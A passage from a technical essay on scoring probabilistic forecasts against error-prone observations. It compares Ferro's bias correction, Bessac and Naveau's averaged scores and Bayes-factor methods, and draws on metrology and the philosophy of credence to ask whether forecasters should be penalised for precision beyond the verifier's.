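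The verifier can detect some of these mistakes from the scores. If the verifier assumes an error rate of 15%, the certain forecaster averages −0.07. A Brier score against the truth cannot be negative, so a clearly negative average over a long record means that something in the error model is wrong.

The correction breaks down as $a+b$ approaches 1. Liu and Chen prove that the reading carries no information about the truth exactly when the two error rates sum to 1, and the formula then divides by zero. When the sum is slightly below 1, the scores are defined but vary widely with the reading. For example, when $1-a-b$ is 0.05 and the error rates are equal, a forecast of 1 scores either −9.5 or 10.5.

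### Shared errors

The correction also requires the observation's errors to be independent of the forecast, given the true outcome. The forecast and the reading will tend to agree because both relate to the same event, but the forecaster must not be able to predict when the instrument will be wrong.

A forecaster who can predict the instrument's errors gets better scores than he deserves. Suppose he always predicts the reading of the 90% instrument correctly, including its mistakes, and gives that outcome a probability of 1. He is wrong about the event 10% of the time, so his true Brier score is 0.10. But the reading always matches his forecast, so his corrected score is always −0.125, which is better than the average corrected score of a forecaster who always knows the truth.

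Weather forecasters run this risk whenever they use an analysis as the observation, because the forecast starts from an earlier analysis made with the same model. For wind speed, Bowler estimated that the correlation between analysis errors and forecast errors was 0.83 for forecasts 12 hours ahead and 0.33 at 72 hours. He put the typical analysis error at 0.6 metres per second. If the typical forecast error at 12 hours were 1 metre per second, a correlation of 0.83 would make it look like 0.6. A verifier who then subtracted the analysis error as if it were independent would get about 0.06 and conclude that the forecasts were almost perfect. Correcting for the analysis error would therefore give a worse estimate here than ignoring it.

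Independence can fail even when the instrument has nothing to do with the forecast. With Bowler's balloon errors, a true wind of 10.5 metres per second has a 38% chance of reading below a threshold of 10, while a true wind of 15 has less than one chance in a thousand. Forecasters are usually surest when the wind is far from the threshold, and the instrument rarely misclassifies those cases. The simple version of the correction uses one average error rate for every occasion, so it overestimates how often the instrument is wrong when forecasters are confident. For yes/no events defined by a threshold, it can therefore favour sharp forecasts unfairly.

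Ramon, Ferro and two colleagues tested corrections of this kind on seasonal wind forecasts in *Uncertainties in the observational reference*. They report that verifiers can approximate a forecasting system's true skill whichever dataset serves as the observation, and they measure the error from choosing a dataset arbitrarily. To address the threshold problem, they let the false-yes and false-no rates depend on the forecast probability.

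This makes the average score right again, but the score is no longer proper. A forecaster who changes his probability also changes the error rates the verifier applies to him, and he may be able to gain from that.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) applied this version of the correction to forecasts of extreme heat. Their two reference datasets, the ERA5 reanalysis and ECMWF's operational analysis, often disagree about which cases are records. In 2022, ERA5 contained about 623,000 cases of record heat and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. Wessel and colleagues treated each dataset in turn as the truth and estimated the other's error rates separately for each month and for ten ranges of forecast probability.

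Without the correction, the AI models scored better than ECMWF's conventional ensemble when checked against the operational analysis. When checked against ERA5, they scored about as well as the ensemble at moderate heat thresholds and worse at the highest ones. With the correction, they scored better than the ensemble against both datasets.

This result is hard to interpret. When ERA5 is treated as the truth, the score against the truth can be calculated directly. With exact error rates, the corrected score would match that direct score, including the conventional ensemble's lead at the highest thresholds. The corrected scores put the AI models ahead instead, so approximations in the error rates probably explain the difference. Wessel and colleagues pooled the rates over all grid cells and several forecast ranges, and used the same pair of rates for every forecast below 10%. Records are rare,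 so a large share of the forecasts probably fell into that group. They also warn that the estimates become unreliable where $1-a-b$ is below 0.05, and mark the thresholds beyond which this happens. The station measurements are better evidence for the AI models, because neither model was trained on them directly.

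## Bessac and Naveau's average over possible truths

Ferro's corrected scores are right on average, but individual scores vary widely. Bessac and Naveau treat the truth as a hidden variable, use Bayes' rule to work out from the reading what it might have been, and average the forecast's score over those possibilities. The resulting scores vary less than Ferro's, and Bessac and Naveau state that these scores equal, on average, the scores against the truth. This is true for a forecast that never changes, but not when the forecaster has information about the truth beyond what the reading provides.

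If $s_0(F,x)$ is the ordinary score of forecast $F$ when the truth is $x$, their score is

$$s(F,y) = E\left[s_0(F,X) \mid Y=y\right]$$

This average has the smallest mean squared distance from the unknown true score of any number a verifier could calculate from the observation. With the logarithmic score, it has the same form as the cross-entropy score, and with the Brier score, it is Renooij's score before rescaling. Bessac and Naveau add formulas for quantities such as wind speed and rainfall, and study how individual scores are spread around their average.

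### Normal and gamma errors

In their additive model, the truth is normally distributed with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the instrument adds an independent normal error with variance $r^2$. Given a reading $y$, the truth is again normal. Its mean $\bar y$ is a weighted average of the reading and $\mu_0$, and its variance is $w = \sigma_0^2 r^2/(\sigma_0^2+r^2)$. The logarithmic score of a normal forecast with mean $m$ and variance $v$ becomes

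$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi v) + \frac{(\bar y - m)^2 + w}{2v}, \qquad \bar y = \frac{r^2\mu_0 + \sigma_0^2\,y}{r^2+\sigma_0^2}$$

Suppose temperatures average 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and a thermometer with a standard error of 1 reads 20. The verifier estimates that the temperature was 19, give or take 0.9, and scores the forecast against that estimate. Ferro's version would compare the forecast with 20, without using the climate.

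Normal errors don't suit rainfall, which can't be negative and is usually skewed. For such quantities Bessac and Naveau multiply the truth by a random error factor. The truth follows a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, with shape $\alpha_0$ and rate $\beta_0$. The error factor follows an inverse gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. They chose this pair because the truth given the reading is then another gamma distribution, with mean

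$$E[X \mid Y=y] = \frac{\alpha_0 + a}{\beta_0 + b/y}$$

In one of their settings, $\alpha_0=7$, $\beta_0=2$, $a=9$ and $b=8$, so the true value averages 3.5. A reading of 3.5 implies a true value of about 3.7, give or take 0.9. A reading of 7 implies about 5.1, give or take 1.3, so the true value is less certain when the reading is larger. The model does not allow readings of zero, so a verifier would have to treat dry days separately.

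### Why the scores vary less

In their 2018 preprint, Naveau and Bessac proved that, for any given forecast, their score varies no more than the score against the truth, which varies no more than Ferro's. For example, if the instrument is right 90% of the time and someone forecasts 0.9 on every occasion, all three Brier scores average 0.41, with standard deviations of 0.32 for theirs, 0.40 for the score against the truth and 0.50 for Ferro's.

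The reduction comes from the prior, which replaces part of what the reading would have contributed. Suppose the instrument is no better than a coin toss. The verifier's probability then stays at one half whatever the reading, and a constant forecast of 0.9 scores exactly 0.41 every time. That is the right average, but the observations contribute nothing to it, because anyone who knows how often the event happens can work out the long-run score of a constant forecast.

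This limits what their simulation can show. They gave the truth a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and tested whether a score could tell other normal forecasts from the "perfect" one, which has the same distribution as the truth. Each test used 1,000 observations and rejected a forecast if its average score was too far from the perfect forecast's true expected score. They repeated the test 10,000 times for each forecast, with error variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

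Their score detected imperfect forecasts about as well as scoring against the truth did. Scoring against the raw readings rejected the perfect forecast too often, and did so more often as the errors in the readings grew. An error variance of 1 raises the perfect forecast's average logarithmic score by 0.125, while chance typically moves the average of 1,000 scores against the truth by only 0.022.

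The simulation is good evidence against ignoring observation error. It is weaker evidence for Bessac and Naveau's score, because the verifier needs to know the distribution of the truth to calculate it. In this simulation that distribution is the perfect forecast, so the verifier could have compared the forecasts with it directly.

### Wind speeds in Wisconsin

Bessac and Naveau also scored a weather model's wind forecasts for one station in Wisconsin in January 2012, using 744 hourly measurements. They took the variance of the measurement error, 0.25, from earlier work, and the distribution of the true wind from a statistical model they had already fitted to the region. The standard deviations of individual scores are in brackets.

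| Score | Ideal average | Against the measurements | Bessac and Naveau's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.76 | 1.97 (1.52) | 1.81 (1.15) |
| CRPS | 0.73 | 0.82 (0.67) | 0.73 (0.48) |

Their averages are closer to the ideal ones, and the individual scores vary less. But nobody knew the true winds, so the ideal averages have to come from the fitted distribution, which is also the prior in their score. The close agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The fitted distribution may also be too wide, because it was fitted to measurements that contained errors.

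Bessac and Naveau describe their examples as idealised cases in which the distributions and their parameters are known, and suggest that verifiers who don't know the parameters could put priors on them too. A wrong prior can distort the average score of even a constant forecast. If the event happens half the time but the verifier believes it happens 30% of the time, a constant forecast of 0.9 gets an average score of 0.47 with the 90% instrument instead of 0.41. Ferro's correction avoids this error because it uses no prior.

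### Skewed scores

Bessac and Naveau warn that an average can be unrepresentative when a few scores are very poor. The logarithmic score of a normal forecast is a constant plus a multiple of the squared error, so its distribution has a long tail of poor scores. For their perfect forecast, 68% of scores against the truth are better than the mean of 2.11, and the median is 1.84.

Bessac and Naveau therefore compared whole distributions of scores using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This distance separated imperfect forecasts from the perfect one more sharply than the mean score did. To use it this way, verifiers need the distribution of the perfect forecast's scores, which they don't have outside a simulation. Bessac and Naveau leave open which summary of the scores would be best.

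Replacing the mean with another summary has a drawback, because a proper score encourages honesty only when scores are averaged. Suppose verifiers ranked forecasters by their median logarithmic score. A forecaster whose beliefs are normal with a standard deviation of 2 would do best by reporting a standard deviation of 1.35, about two thirds of the one he believes. The median rewards this unjustified precision because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst scores are. The mean may describe a typical score poorly and may need a lot of data, but it doesn't create this incentive.

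### The condition behind the equal averages

Bessac and Naveau state that their score has the same average as the true score "for any forecast cdf F", meaning any forecast distribution. Their proof holds $F$ fixed while the truth and the observation vary, and it is correct under that assumption. It uses the standard rule that averaging over the possible truths for each observation, and then over the observations, gives the overall average.

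Real forecasts change from one occasion to the next, and good ones change with the truth. The rule then still works if the forecast adds nothing about the truth once the verifier has the observation:

$$P(X \mid Y, F) = P(X \mid Y)$$

As with the cross-entropy score, the verifier's probabilities must still be correct when we look only at occasions on which the forecaster gave the same forecast. The next table shows what happens with the 90% instrument when this condition holds and when it fails.

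| Forecaster | Does the forecast add anything to the reading? | Brier score against the truth | Bessac and Naveau's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.5 | No | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always says 0.9 | No | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Can predict the reading but knows nothing else, gives the outcome it favours 0.9 | No | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always knows the truth, gives it 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.154 |
| Always knows the truth, gives it 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.18 |

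The certain forecaster gets 0.1 when the reading agrees with him and 0.9 when it doesn't, so his average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, but his true score is always 0. The claim about variance also fails for him, since his true score never varies and Bessac and Naveau's score has a standard deviation of 0.24.

For the Brier score, the error has an exact formula. When $(f-x)^2$ is multiplied out, the only term that involves both the forecast and the truth is $-2fx$. The verifier replaces $x$ in that term by his own probability, which loses any connection between forecast and truth that the reading doesn't explain. As a result,

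$$\text{their average} - \text{true average} = 2\,E\left[\mathrm{Cov}(f, X \mid Y)\right]$$

The covariance measures how far the forecast rises and falls with the truth among occasions with the same reading. It is 0.09 for the certain forecaster, which gives the error of 0.18, and 0.072 for the cautious one, who knows as much but moves his forecasts less. The score therefore penalises a forecaster for extra knowledge, and the penalty is larger when he uses that knowledge more confidently.

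The same thing happens with continuous quantities. In Bessac and Naveau's simulation, the "perfect" forecast is the same on every occasion, so it has no resolution. Suppose, with an error variance of 1, that another forecaster predicts each value with a standard error of 0.5. His true logarithmic score would average 0.73, far better than the perfect forecast's 2.11. Under their method he would average 3.73, far worse.

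Ferro's correction instead requires the observation to be independent of the forecast given the truth. If the instrument makes both kinds of mistake, the two conditions can both hold only when the forecast is unrelated to the event. A verifier can therefore rely on at most one of them when the forecaster has some skill.

Which condition is more plausible depends on the observation. A thermometer's errors usually have nothing to do with the forecast, which favours Ferro's condition. A weather centre's analysis draws on the centre's own earlier forecast. A well-made analysis already contains the information that forecast could add, so Bessac and Naveau's condition may be nearly true. The verifier would then have to use the centre's own estimate of the remaining uncertainty, because treating the analysis as an independent reading would violate the additive model. Another centre's forecast might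 still contain information the analysis lacks.

### Using the forecast as evidence

The 2018 preprint contains a way round the problem that the 2021 article leaves out. Naveau and Bessac consider a forecast value $Z$ that, like the observation, is an imperfect reading of the hidden truth. They propose averaging the score over the truth given both:

$$s(F,(y,z)) = E\left[s_0(F,X) \mid Y=y,\, Z=z\right]$$

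They present this mainly as a way of reducing variance, and still state that the averages are equal for a given forecast distribution. But the change also removes the bias against a better-informed forecaster, provided his forecast depends only on $Z$.

The preprint mentions a case in which the truth has variance 1, and the observation and $Z$ each add an independent error of variance 1. A forecaster who uses $Z$ therefore has exactly as much information about the truth as the observation provides. His best single-value forecast is halfway between $Z$ and the truth's average. The table compares his squared errors with those of someone who always forecasts that average.

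| Method | Forecasts the average | Uses $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Against the truth | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Averaged over the truth given the reading | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Averaged over the truth given the reading and $Z$ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Against the raw reading | 2.0 | 1.5 |

If the verifier uses only the reading, the 2021 article's method gives the informed forecaster no credit for what he knows. Adding $Z$ corrects this, but the verifier then has to know how accurate $Z$ is, and he is usually scoring forecasts to find out how accurate they are. In the instrument example, a verifier who assumed that the certain forecaster was always right would give him a score of 0 whatever the readings were, and would give an overconfident bluffer the same score on the same assumption. The verifier could estimate accuracy from a long record of forecasts and readings, but that needs the kind of calculation Bowler and Ferro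 had already proposed.

The table's last row shows that raw readings overstate both errors by the same amount, so the difference between the forecasters' errors is correct. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, proved a general version of this for economic forecasts. Unlike Bessac and Naveau, they let forecasts depend on whatever the forecasters knew. They assume that nobody could have used that information to predict the average measurement error. Under this assumption, squared error and a family of related scores for forecasts of an average give the correct expected difference between forecasters. This is not guaranteed for forecasts of a median.

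They tested this on forecasts of American economic growth, which has several imperfect measures. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should beat those made two or four quarters ahead, and the evidence that they did was stronger when the measure of growth was more precise.

A yes/no reading doesn't meet Bessac and Naveau's assumption as it stands. When the certain forecaster says 1, the 90% instrument's readings average 0.9, so the average error is predictable. Subtracting 0.1 from each reading and dividing by 0.8 removes this predictable error and turns readings of 1 and 0 into 1.125 and −0.125. The squared distance between the forecast and the rescaled reading is Ferro's corrected Brier score plus a constant. Bessac and Naveau's method instead moves the readings closer together, to 0.9 and 0.1.

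### Comparing models by the probability of the observations

Bayes' rule doesn't have to lead to a penalty for knowing more than the verifier. Duc and Saito (2018), in *Verification in the presence of observation errors*, use it to judge which model is more plausible given the observations, instead of to guess the truth behind each reading. If the verifier has no prior preference between two models, the ratio of their plausibilities equals the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the observations, which is called a *Bayes factor*. For a single reading, a model that gives truth $x$ the probability $f(x)$ gives the reading $y$ the probability

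$$P(y \mid f) = \sum_x P(y \mid x)\,f(x)$$

This calculation uses the forecast in place of the verifier's prior, so it includes the model's own information. The score is minus the logarithm of this probability, which is the logarithmic score under the perturbed-ensemble method. Duc and Saito show that, apart from rescaling, the logarithmic score is the only one that is both strictly proper and *local*, meaning it depends only on the probability given to what was observed.

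Their method doesn't penalise a sharper model that is correct. With the 90% instrument, the certain forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to a reading that matches his forecast, and the cautious one gives it 0.82. Each match multiplies the odds in favour of the certain forecaster by 1.10, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.56. In 100 cases with the expected 90 matches, the Bayes factor favours him by about 12 to 1. A forecaster who was equally certain but wrong one time in ten would match about 82 readings, and the Bayes factor against him would be about 43 million to 1.

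These scores share the weaknesses of the perturbed-ensemble method. A large observation error can hide overconfidence, and the scores change with the instrument, so Bayes factors are reliable only when both models are scored against the same observations. For example, the certain forecaster averages 0.469 bits with the 90% instrument, but the cautious one would average 0.195 bits with an instrument that is right 99% of the time, and so would appear to be better.

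Duc and Saito also apply the method to more familiar measures. With normal observation errors, it gives a mean squared error with weights that remove the units, so verifiers can combine temperatures and wind speeds. It also measures how uneven a rank histogram is, using the divergence between the observed shares of each position and equal shares. Saetra and colleagues found that outliers fell from roughly 25% to 10% for ocean waves. In an ensemble of 51 runs, that fall would reduce the divergence from about 0.41 bits to 0.05 if the other positions were equally common.

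## What each side assumes about truth and evidence

The proposals treat extra precision differently because they make different assumptions about how the forecast $F$, the truth $X$ and the observation $Y$ are related. Penalising a forecaster for being more certain than the verifying distribution relies on Bessac and Naveau's condition, $P(X \mid Y, F) = P(X \mid Y)$, which means that the forecast gives no information about the truth beyond what the observation gives. Ferro's correction and the perturbed-ensemble method instead assume $P(Y \mid X, F) = P(Y \mid X)$, so once the truth is known, the forecast doesn't help predict the instrument's error.

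Four invented medical cases show when each assumption holds.

| How the forecaster and the verifier get their information | Does the forecast add anything about the disease to the verifier's result? | Does the forecast help to predict the verifier's mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster sees a scan, and a laboratory later runs a separate test | Yes | No |
| The forecaster sees a scan, and specialists later make a diagnosis from the same scan and further tests | No, if they use the scan well | Yes |
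| The forecaster sees a scan and also knows which patients the test tends to get wrong | Yes | Yes |
| The forecaster guesses | No | No |

The timing usually counts against a penalty. A forecaster commits himself before anyone collects the evidence used to check his forecast, so if he has any skill, the penalty's assumption holds only if that evidence includes everything he knew. A laboratory test doesn't include what a forecaster learned from a scan, but a panel of specialists can take the scan into account. If the panel has studied the scan and run more tests, and still puts the probability at 90%, a forecaster who said 99% from the scan alone was probably too sure.

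Both assumptions fail in the third case, so no method that relies on either one gives a fair score. Both hold in the fourth case, but only because the forecaster knows nothing.

### The argument for a penalty

Renooij's defence of her score rests on the verifier's inability to check great confidence. Written out in full, the argument for a penalty runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can observe the truth, so nobody can measure how far a forecast was from it.
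2. The verifying distribution is the best available estimate of the truth.
3. If we can't compare a forecast with the truth, we should compare it with the best available estimate.
4. A forecast that differs from the verifying distribution is therefore in error, and should lose marks for the difference.

The opening claim is true of a single forecast, whose distance from the truth a verifier can't measure. But a verifier can still estimate the average distance over many forecasts, as Ferro's correction does. The argument therefore needs a stronger assumption, either that distance from an unobservable truth is meaningless or that the verifying distribution is the best estimate anyone could make.

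### Can a forecast be wrong about something nobody can know?

Metrologists, who study measurement, have argued for decades over whether it makes sense to talk about a measurement's error when nobody can know the true value. Their standard reference, the 1993 *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, describes error and the true value as "unknowable quantities" and defines uncertainty as the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the thing measured.

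The Guide presents uncertainty as a different concept from error. *Truth and uncertainty* (von Clarmann, Compernolle and Hase, 2022) argues that this claim is untenable. It points out that we can define a quantity without being able to find its value. The Colossus of Rhodes had a height, although nobody can measure it now. The paper also argues that the Guide relies implicitly on the true value, because it defines the thing measured as the quantity one intended to measure. Scientists also need to connect uncertainty with error, because to test a theory against an observation, they have to judge whether the observation's error could explain the mismatch.

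*Truth and Uncertainty at the Crossroads* (Possolo, 2021) is a referee's report on an earlier draft. Possolo agrees that the two concepts are not fundamentally different, but he thinks the draft makes the Guide sound more extreme than it is. He adds that error is meaningful even when nobody can observe it, and that statisticians can sometimes estimate its size and direction from repeated measurements. These estimates miss any offset common to all the measurements, because it doesn't show up in the differences between them.

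Metrologists still disagree about whether to define uncertainty in terms of a true value. Kacker, Kessel and Sommer (2020), in *Operational Measurement Uncertainty and Bayesian Probability Distribution*, complain that later documents have undermined the Guide by returning to error relative to a true value. A 2023 official introduction to the Guide defines uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, oppose that definition and argue that metrologists can define uncertainty without mentioning true values, though they take no position on whether true values exist.

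The argument for a penalty gains no support whether or not the true value is meaningful. If it is meaningful, a forecast's distance from it is meaningful too, and the verifier can try to estimate that distance. If it isn't, the verifying distribution is also meaningless, because it is a probability distribution over the true value. A verifier who wants to work only with measured values can still use the perturbed-ensemble method, which doesn't penalise justified precision.

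Mari and colleagues say that most everyday quantities have no single true value because nobody has defined them precisely enough, which gives some support to the penalty. If the temperature at noon varies by two degrees across Paris, a forecast of "the temperature in Paris" to a hundredth of a degree is more precise than the question allows. But the remedy is to define the quantity more precisely. Von Clarmann and colleagues say that atmospheric scientists have to specify the region over which they are averaging. Once they do, a forecaster may be able to predict the average very precisely, and should be free to do so.

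### Is the verifying distribution the best estimate?

The verifying distribution depends on the verifier's prior as well as the measurement. Von Clarmann and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this, and each matches a scoring method.

One way to estimate the true value from a reading is to use prior knowledge and Bayes' rule, as Renooij does, but there is often little reliable prior knowledge to use. Another is to treat every possible value as equally likely beforehand, as Candille and Talagrand in effect do when they centre a distribution on the reading. The result then depends on the choice of scale. If we know only that a droplet is between 1 and 2 units across, the chance that it is less than 1.5 units across is 50% if every diameter is equally likely, but 34% if every volume is. A verifier could therefore mark the same forecast as right or as badly overconfident, depending on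 whether he worked in diameters or volumes.

The remaining way is to state only how probable the reading would be for each possible truth, without saying how probable each truth is. Ferro's correction needs only those probabilities of the reading, because it never estimates what happened on a particular occasion.

A more basic objection to calling the verifying distribution the best estimate is that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, which includes a forecast from someone with a good record. In Renooij's example, the forecaster says 99% and the doctors reach 90% after a positive test. Suppose half of such patients have the disease, the forecaster's 99% forecasts have come true 99% of the time, and his mistakes are unrelated to the test's. His forecast puts the odds at 99 to 1, and the positive test multiplies them by 9. The doctors' best estimate is then 99.9%, so the forecaster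 was, if anything, slightly too cautious. If the test had been negative, they should still have been about 92% sure that the disease had spread.

The forecast can matter even if the doctors don't trust the forecaster completely. Suppose he is new and has no record, and they think he is equally likely to always know the truth or to toss a coin. If he says the disease is certain to have spread and the test is positive, they should be 96% sure that it has, because a coin-tosser would often have disagreed with the test. They should stay at exactly 90% only if they are convinced that his forecast adds nothing to the test result.

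### Judging a forecast against itself

A defender of the penalty can reply that including the forecast in the evidence is circular, because the forecast would then be scored partly against itself. Weather centres already have a version of this problem when they verify a model against their own analyses.

The reply is a good one, and the problem is worse than a little favouritism, because the scoring system would reward a forecaster for misleading the doctors. Suppose the forecaster with the excellent record knows nothing about today's patient. If he admits this by saying 50%, his expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.25 whichever way the test comes out. If he says 99%, the doctors trust him and move their own probability to 99.9% or 92%, depending on the test. His score is then 0.04 when averaged over their updated beliefs, though it would be 0.49 against the truth.

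The verifier has good reason to leave the forecast out of the standard he uses to score it, because it would be unfair to include it, just as it would be unfair to let candidates mark their own exams. But that doesn't make the reading alone the best estimate of the truth, and the argument for a penalty depends on that claim. The verifier can also leave the forecast out without assuming that it contains no information, as Ferro's correction does.

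The verifier can make the procedure less circular by using the forecaster's record on other occasions to decide how much weight to give today's forecast. But if that record comes from readings by the same instrument, he must already have corrected for the instrument's errors, and he could have used the same correction to score the forecasts.

### Asking a second instrument

A second measurement can test the penalty's assumption that the forecast adds nothing to the first reading. Suppose two instruments are each right 90% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the event happens half the time. After the first instrument reads "yes", the second will agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. If the assumption holds, knowing the forecast shouldn't change this figure. If agreement rises to 90% when the forecaster also said yes, the forecast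 contained information that the first reading lacked.

The table gives the results for four forecasters in cases where the first instrument reads "yes".

| Forecaster | Second instrument agrees with the first when he said yes | Second instrument agrees with the first when he said no | How often he said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always knows the truth | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Is right nine times in ten, with mistakes of his own | 89% | 50% | 18% |
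| Can predict the first instrument's reading and nothing else | 82% | Never arises | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 82% | 82% | 50% |

The rise from 82% to 90% shows that a forecaster knew something, but not that he was right to be certain, because a forecaster who is wrong one time in ten produces almost the same rise. The cases where the forecaster and the first instrument disagree are much more informative. In those cases, the second instrument agrees nine times in ten with a forecaster who is always right, but only half the time with one who is wrong one time in ten.

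This also means the check needs little data. If a forecast adds nothing, the second instrument should agree with the forecaster in only 18% of the cases where the forecaster and the first instrument disagree. Three such agreements in a row would have a probability of 0.6%. A forecaster who always knows the truth disagrees with the first instrument in one case in ten, so about thirty patients would provide three disagreements, and only those three patients would need a second test.

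Checking against the second instrument also exposes a forecaster who has only learned to predict the first instrument's mistakes, because the two instruments agree no more often than they would have without his forecast. Ferro's correction would overrate this forecaster.

For quantities such as temperature, a second instrument can even reveal how large the forecaster's errors are without anyone knowing the instruments' errors beforehand. Von Clarmann and colleagues note that three sets of measurements of the same thing are enough to work out the precision of each from the variances of their differences. The forecasts can serve as one of the three sets. If $V_{F1}$ and $V_{F2}$ are the variances of the differences between the forecasts and each thermometer, and $V_{12}$ is the variance of the difference between the thermometers, the variance of the forecast errors is

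$$s^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_{F1} + V_{F2} - V_{12}\right)$$

In the short-range temperature example, the forecast's standard error is 0.5 degrees and each thermometer's is 1 degree. The three pairwise differences have variances of 1.25, 1.25 and 2, which give the correct forecast error variance of 0.25. With 100 forecasts, this estimate would have a standard error of about 0.13.

This argument assumes that the two instruments' errors are independent. If half of each instrument's mistakes are ones that the other also makes, the two agree 90% of the time even without a forecast. A verifier who compared that with the calculated figure of 82% would wrongly credit the forecaster with extra knowledge. The verifier can avoid this by measuring how often the instruments agree across all cases, then checking whether that rate changes when the forecast is taken into account. A forecaster who shares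 the second instrument's mistakes can also look better informed than he is. Agreement above 90% would be a warning sign, since even someone who knew the truth couldn't raise it above that.

Comparisons between instruments can't reveal an error that all of them share. Von Clarmann and colleagues concede this, and recommend keeping an error estimate until a serious comparison contradicts it. Anyone verifying a forecast has to treat the error estimate as provisional in the same way. Every method that uses an error model has this problem, including Renooij's, so it doesn't support penalising precision.

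### What should a probability match?

Philosophers have a related dispute about what makes one degree of belief, or *credence*, better than another. In *Chance, Credence and Circles* (Cariani, 2016), a critical discussion of a book by Richard Pettigrew, the main standards for judging a credence are the truth and objective chance. Objective chance is the probability an event has regardless of what anyone believes.

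An argument that Cariani traces to James Joyce assumes that credences aim at truth. It measures inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, much as the Brier score does. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. His total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the weather. Someone who gave each 50% would always get 0.50, so the incoherent credences are always worse. On this view, a forecaster who was certain and right has no inaccuracy, so a penalty for being surer than the verifier would not measure any inaccuracy.

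Alan Hájek proposed chance as the standard instead. Cariani gives the example of Steph, who is certain that Diana has a 40% chance of making a basketball shot, yet is 90% confident that she will make it. If we use the squared distance between Steph's confidence and the chance, his penalty is $(0.9 - 0.4)^2 = 0.25$ whether or not the ball goes in. The part of Renooij's score that the forecaster can affect has the same formula, but with the verifier's probability in place of the chance.

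Steph's confidence seems wrong because he has no reason to depart from the chance. A similar intuition may make Renooij's penalty attractive. The philosopher David Lewis held that someone who knows an event has a 50% chance should be 50% confident of it. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* quotes an exception Lewis allowed, that "reliable news from the future" about the event could legitimately change the person's confidence. If Steph had received such news that Diana would score, 90% might have been too low, but Hájek's measure would still penalise him for moving away from 40%. The forecaster who has seen the scan is in a similar position, although the scan is not news from the future.

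Pettigrew rejects chance as the target because he sees chances as "information-losing summaries of the truths", and he sees no reason for someone who cares about truth to match a summary. This objection applies even more clearly to the verifier's probability. The doctors' 90% summarises one test result and some incidence figures. It isn't even a chance, because the disease has either spread or not by the time they run the test, and the only uncertainty left is in the doctors' knowledge.

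Pettigrew also criticises Steph in another way, while still scoring credences by their closeness to the truth. He uses the chances to calculate each credence's expected penalty. If the chance of scoring is 40%, a credence of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.49, and a credence of 0.4 has one of 0.24. Steph's credence is therefore irrational, because for every chance he has left open, a rival credence has a lower expected penalty.

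Cariani objects that this argument may assume what it sets out to prove. Calculated from Steph's own credence of 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.09 for a credence of 0.9 and 0.34 for one of 0.4. Telling him to use the chances in the calculation instead already requires him to defer to them. The objection is stronger against scoring. The doctors expect a forecast of 99% to do worse than one of 90%, but the forecaster who has seen the scan expects the opposite. Treating the doctors' calculation as the verdict assumes that he should defer to people who know less.

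The deference can be reasonable in Steph's case. Under Pettigrew's principle, people should follow the chances after taking account of their total evidence, so a forecaster's private evidence would count in his favour.

A third view is that a credence should match what the evidence supports. This fits the intuition that a wild guess deserves no credit, even if it turns out to be right. It also seems the most promising basis for a penalty, since the complaint about the 99% forecast is that it went beyond the evidence. But the relevant evidence is what the forecaster had when he made the forecast. The scan may have justified 99%, and the doctors would have to look at the scan to find out, rather than run a different test.

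### If probabilities don't exist in the world

Talagrand and colleagues say that a forecast probability describes only our uncertainty and has "no objective existence", so nobody knows it any better after the event than before. This view seems to remove the question of whether the probability was right. Like Bröcker and Smith, they conclude that verifiers can rarely judge a single forecast.

If that is right, the verifier's probability does not exist objectively either. It describes the verifier's uncertainty, so when it differs from the forecast, two people with different information are disagreeing. This is hard to reconcile with the observational-probability method, which uses the verifier's probability as the observation.

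Before rescaling, Renooij's penalty doesn't depend on whether the forecaster or the verifier is wrong. If one gives 99% and the other 90%, the squared difference is 0.0081 either way. Douven's *Scoring in Context* reports a similar axiom from Selten, the economist who rejected infinite penalties: when one probability distribution is scored against another, the result shouldn't depend on which is taken to be true. This symmetry is sensible in a measure of disagreement, but it makes the penalty a poor basis for blaming one side.

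Talagrand and colleagues exempt the forecasts in dispute from their rule about single forecasts. If an ensemble has an unusually small spread and the observation falls inside it, they count the forecast as a success, because the small spread correctly indicated that the forecast would be unusually accurate. They count the forecast as a failure if the observation falls well outside the spread.

This works only when the observation is accurate enough. Suppose a forecaster claims a standard error of 0.25 degrees, so the temperature should be within half a degree of his forecast 95% of the time. If his real standard error is 1 degree, it will be that close only 38% of the time, so a single perfect observation is fairly informative. If the thermometer itself has a standard error of 1 degree, its reading will be within half a degree of the forecast 37% of the time if his claim is justified and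 28% if it isn't. One reading is then almost no evidence of whether his precision was justified. Renooij's claim is correct here, but a reading that can't be used to distinguish justified from unjustified precision gives no reason to penalise either.

Verifiers also don't normally penalise precision just because they can't check it. Talagrand and colleagues discuss how many forecasts it would take to tell a probability of 132/200 from one of 133/200, and cite an estimate by Candille that implies something like 100,000, even with an ordinary known outcome. They conclude that such fine distinctions are of little use to anyone, but they don't suggest penalising a forecaster who says 66.5% instead of 65%.

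### What is the score for?

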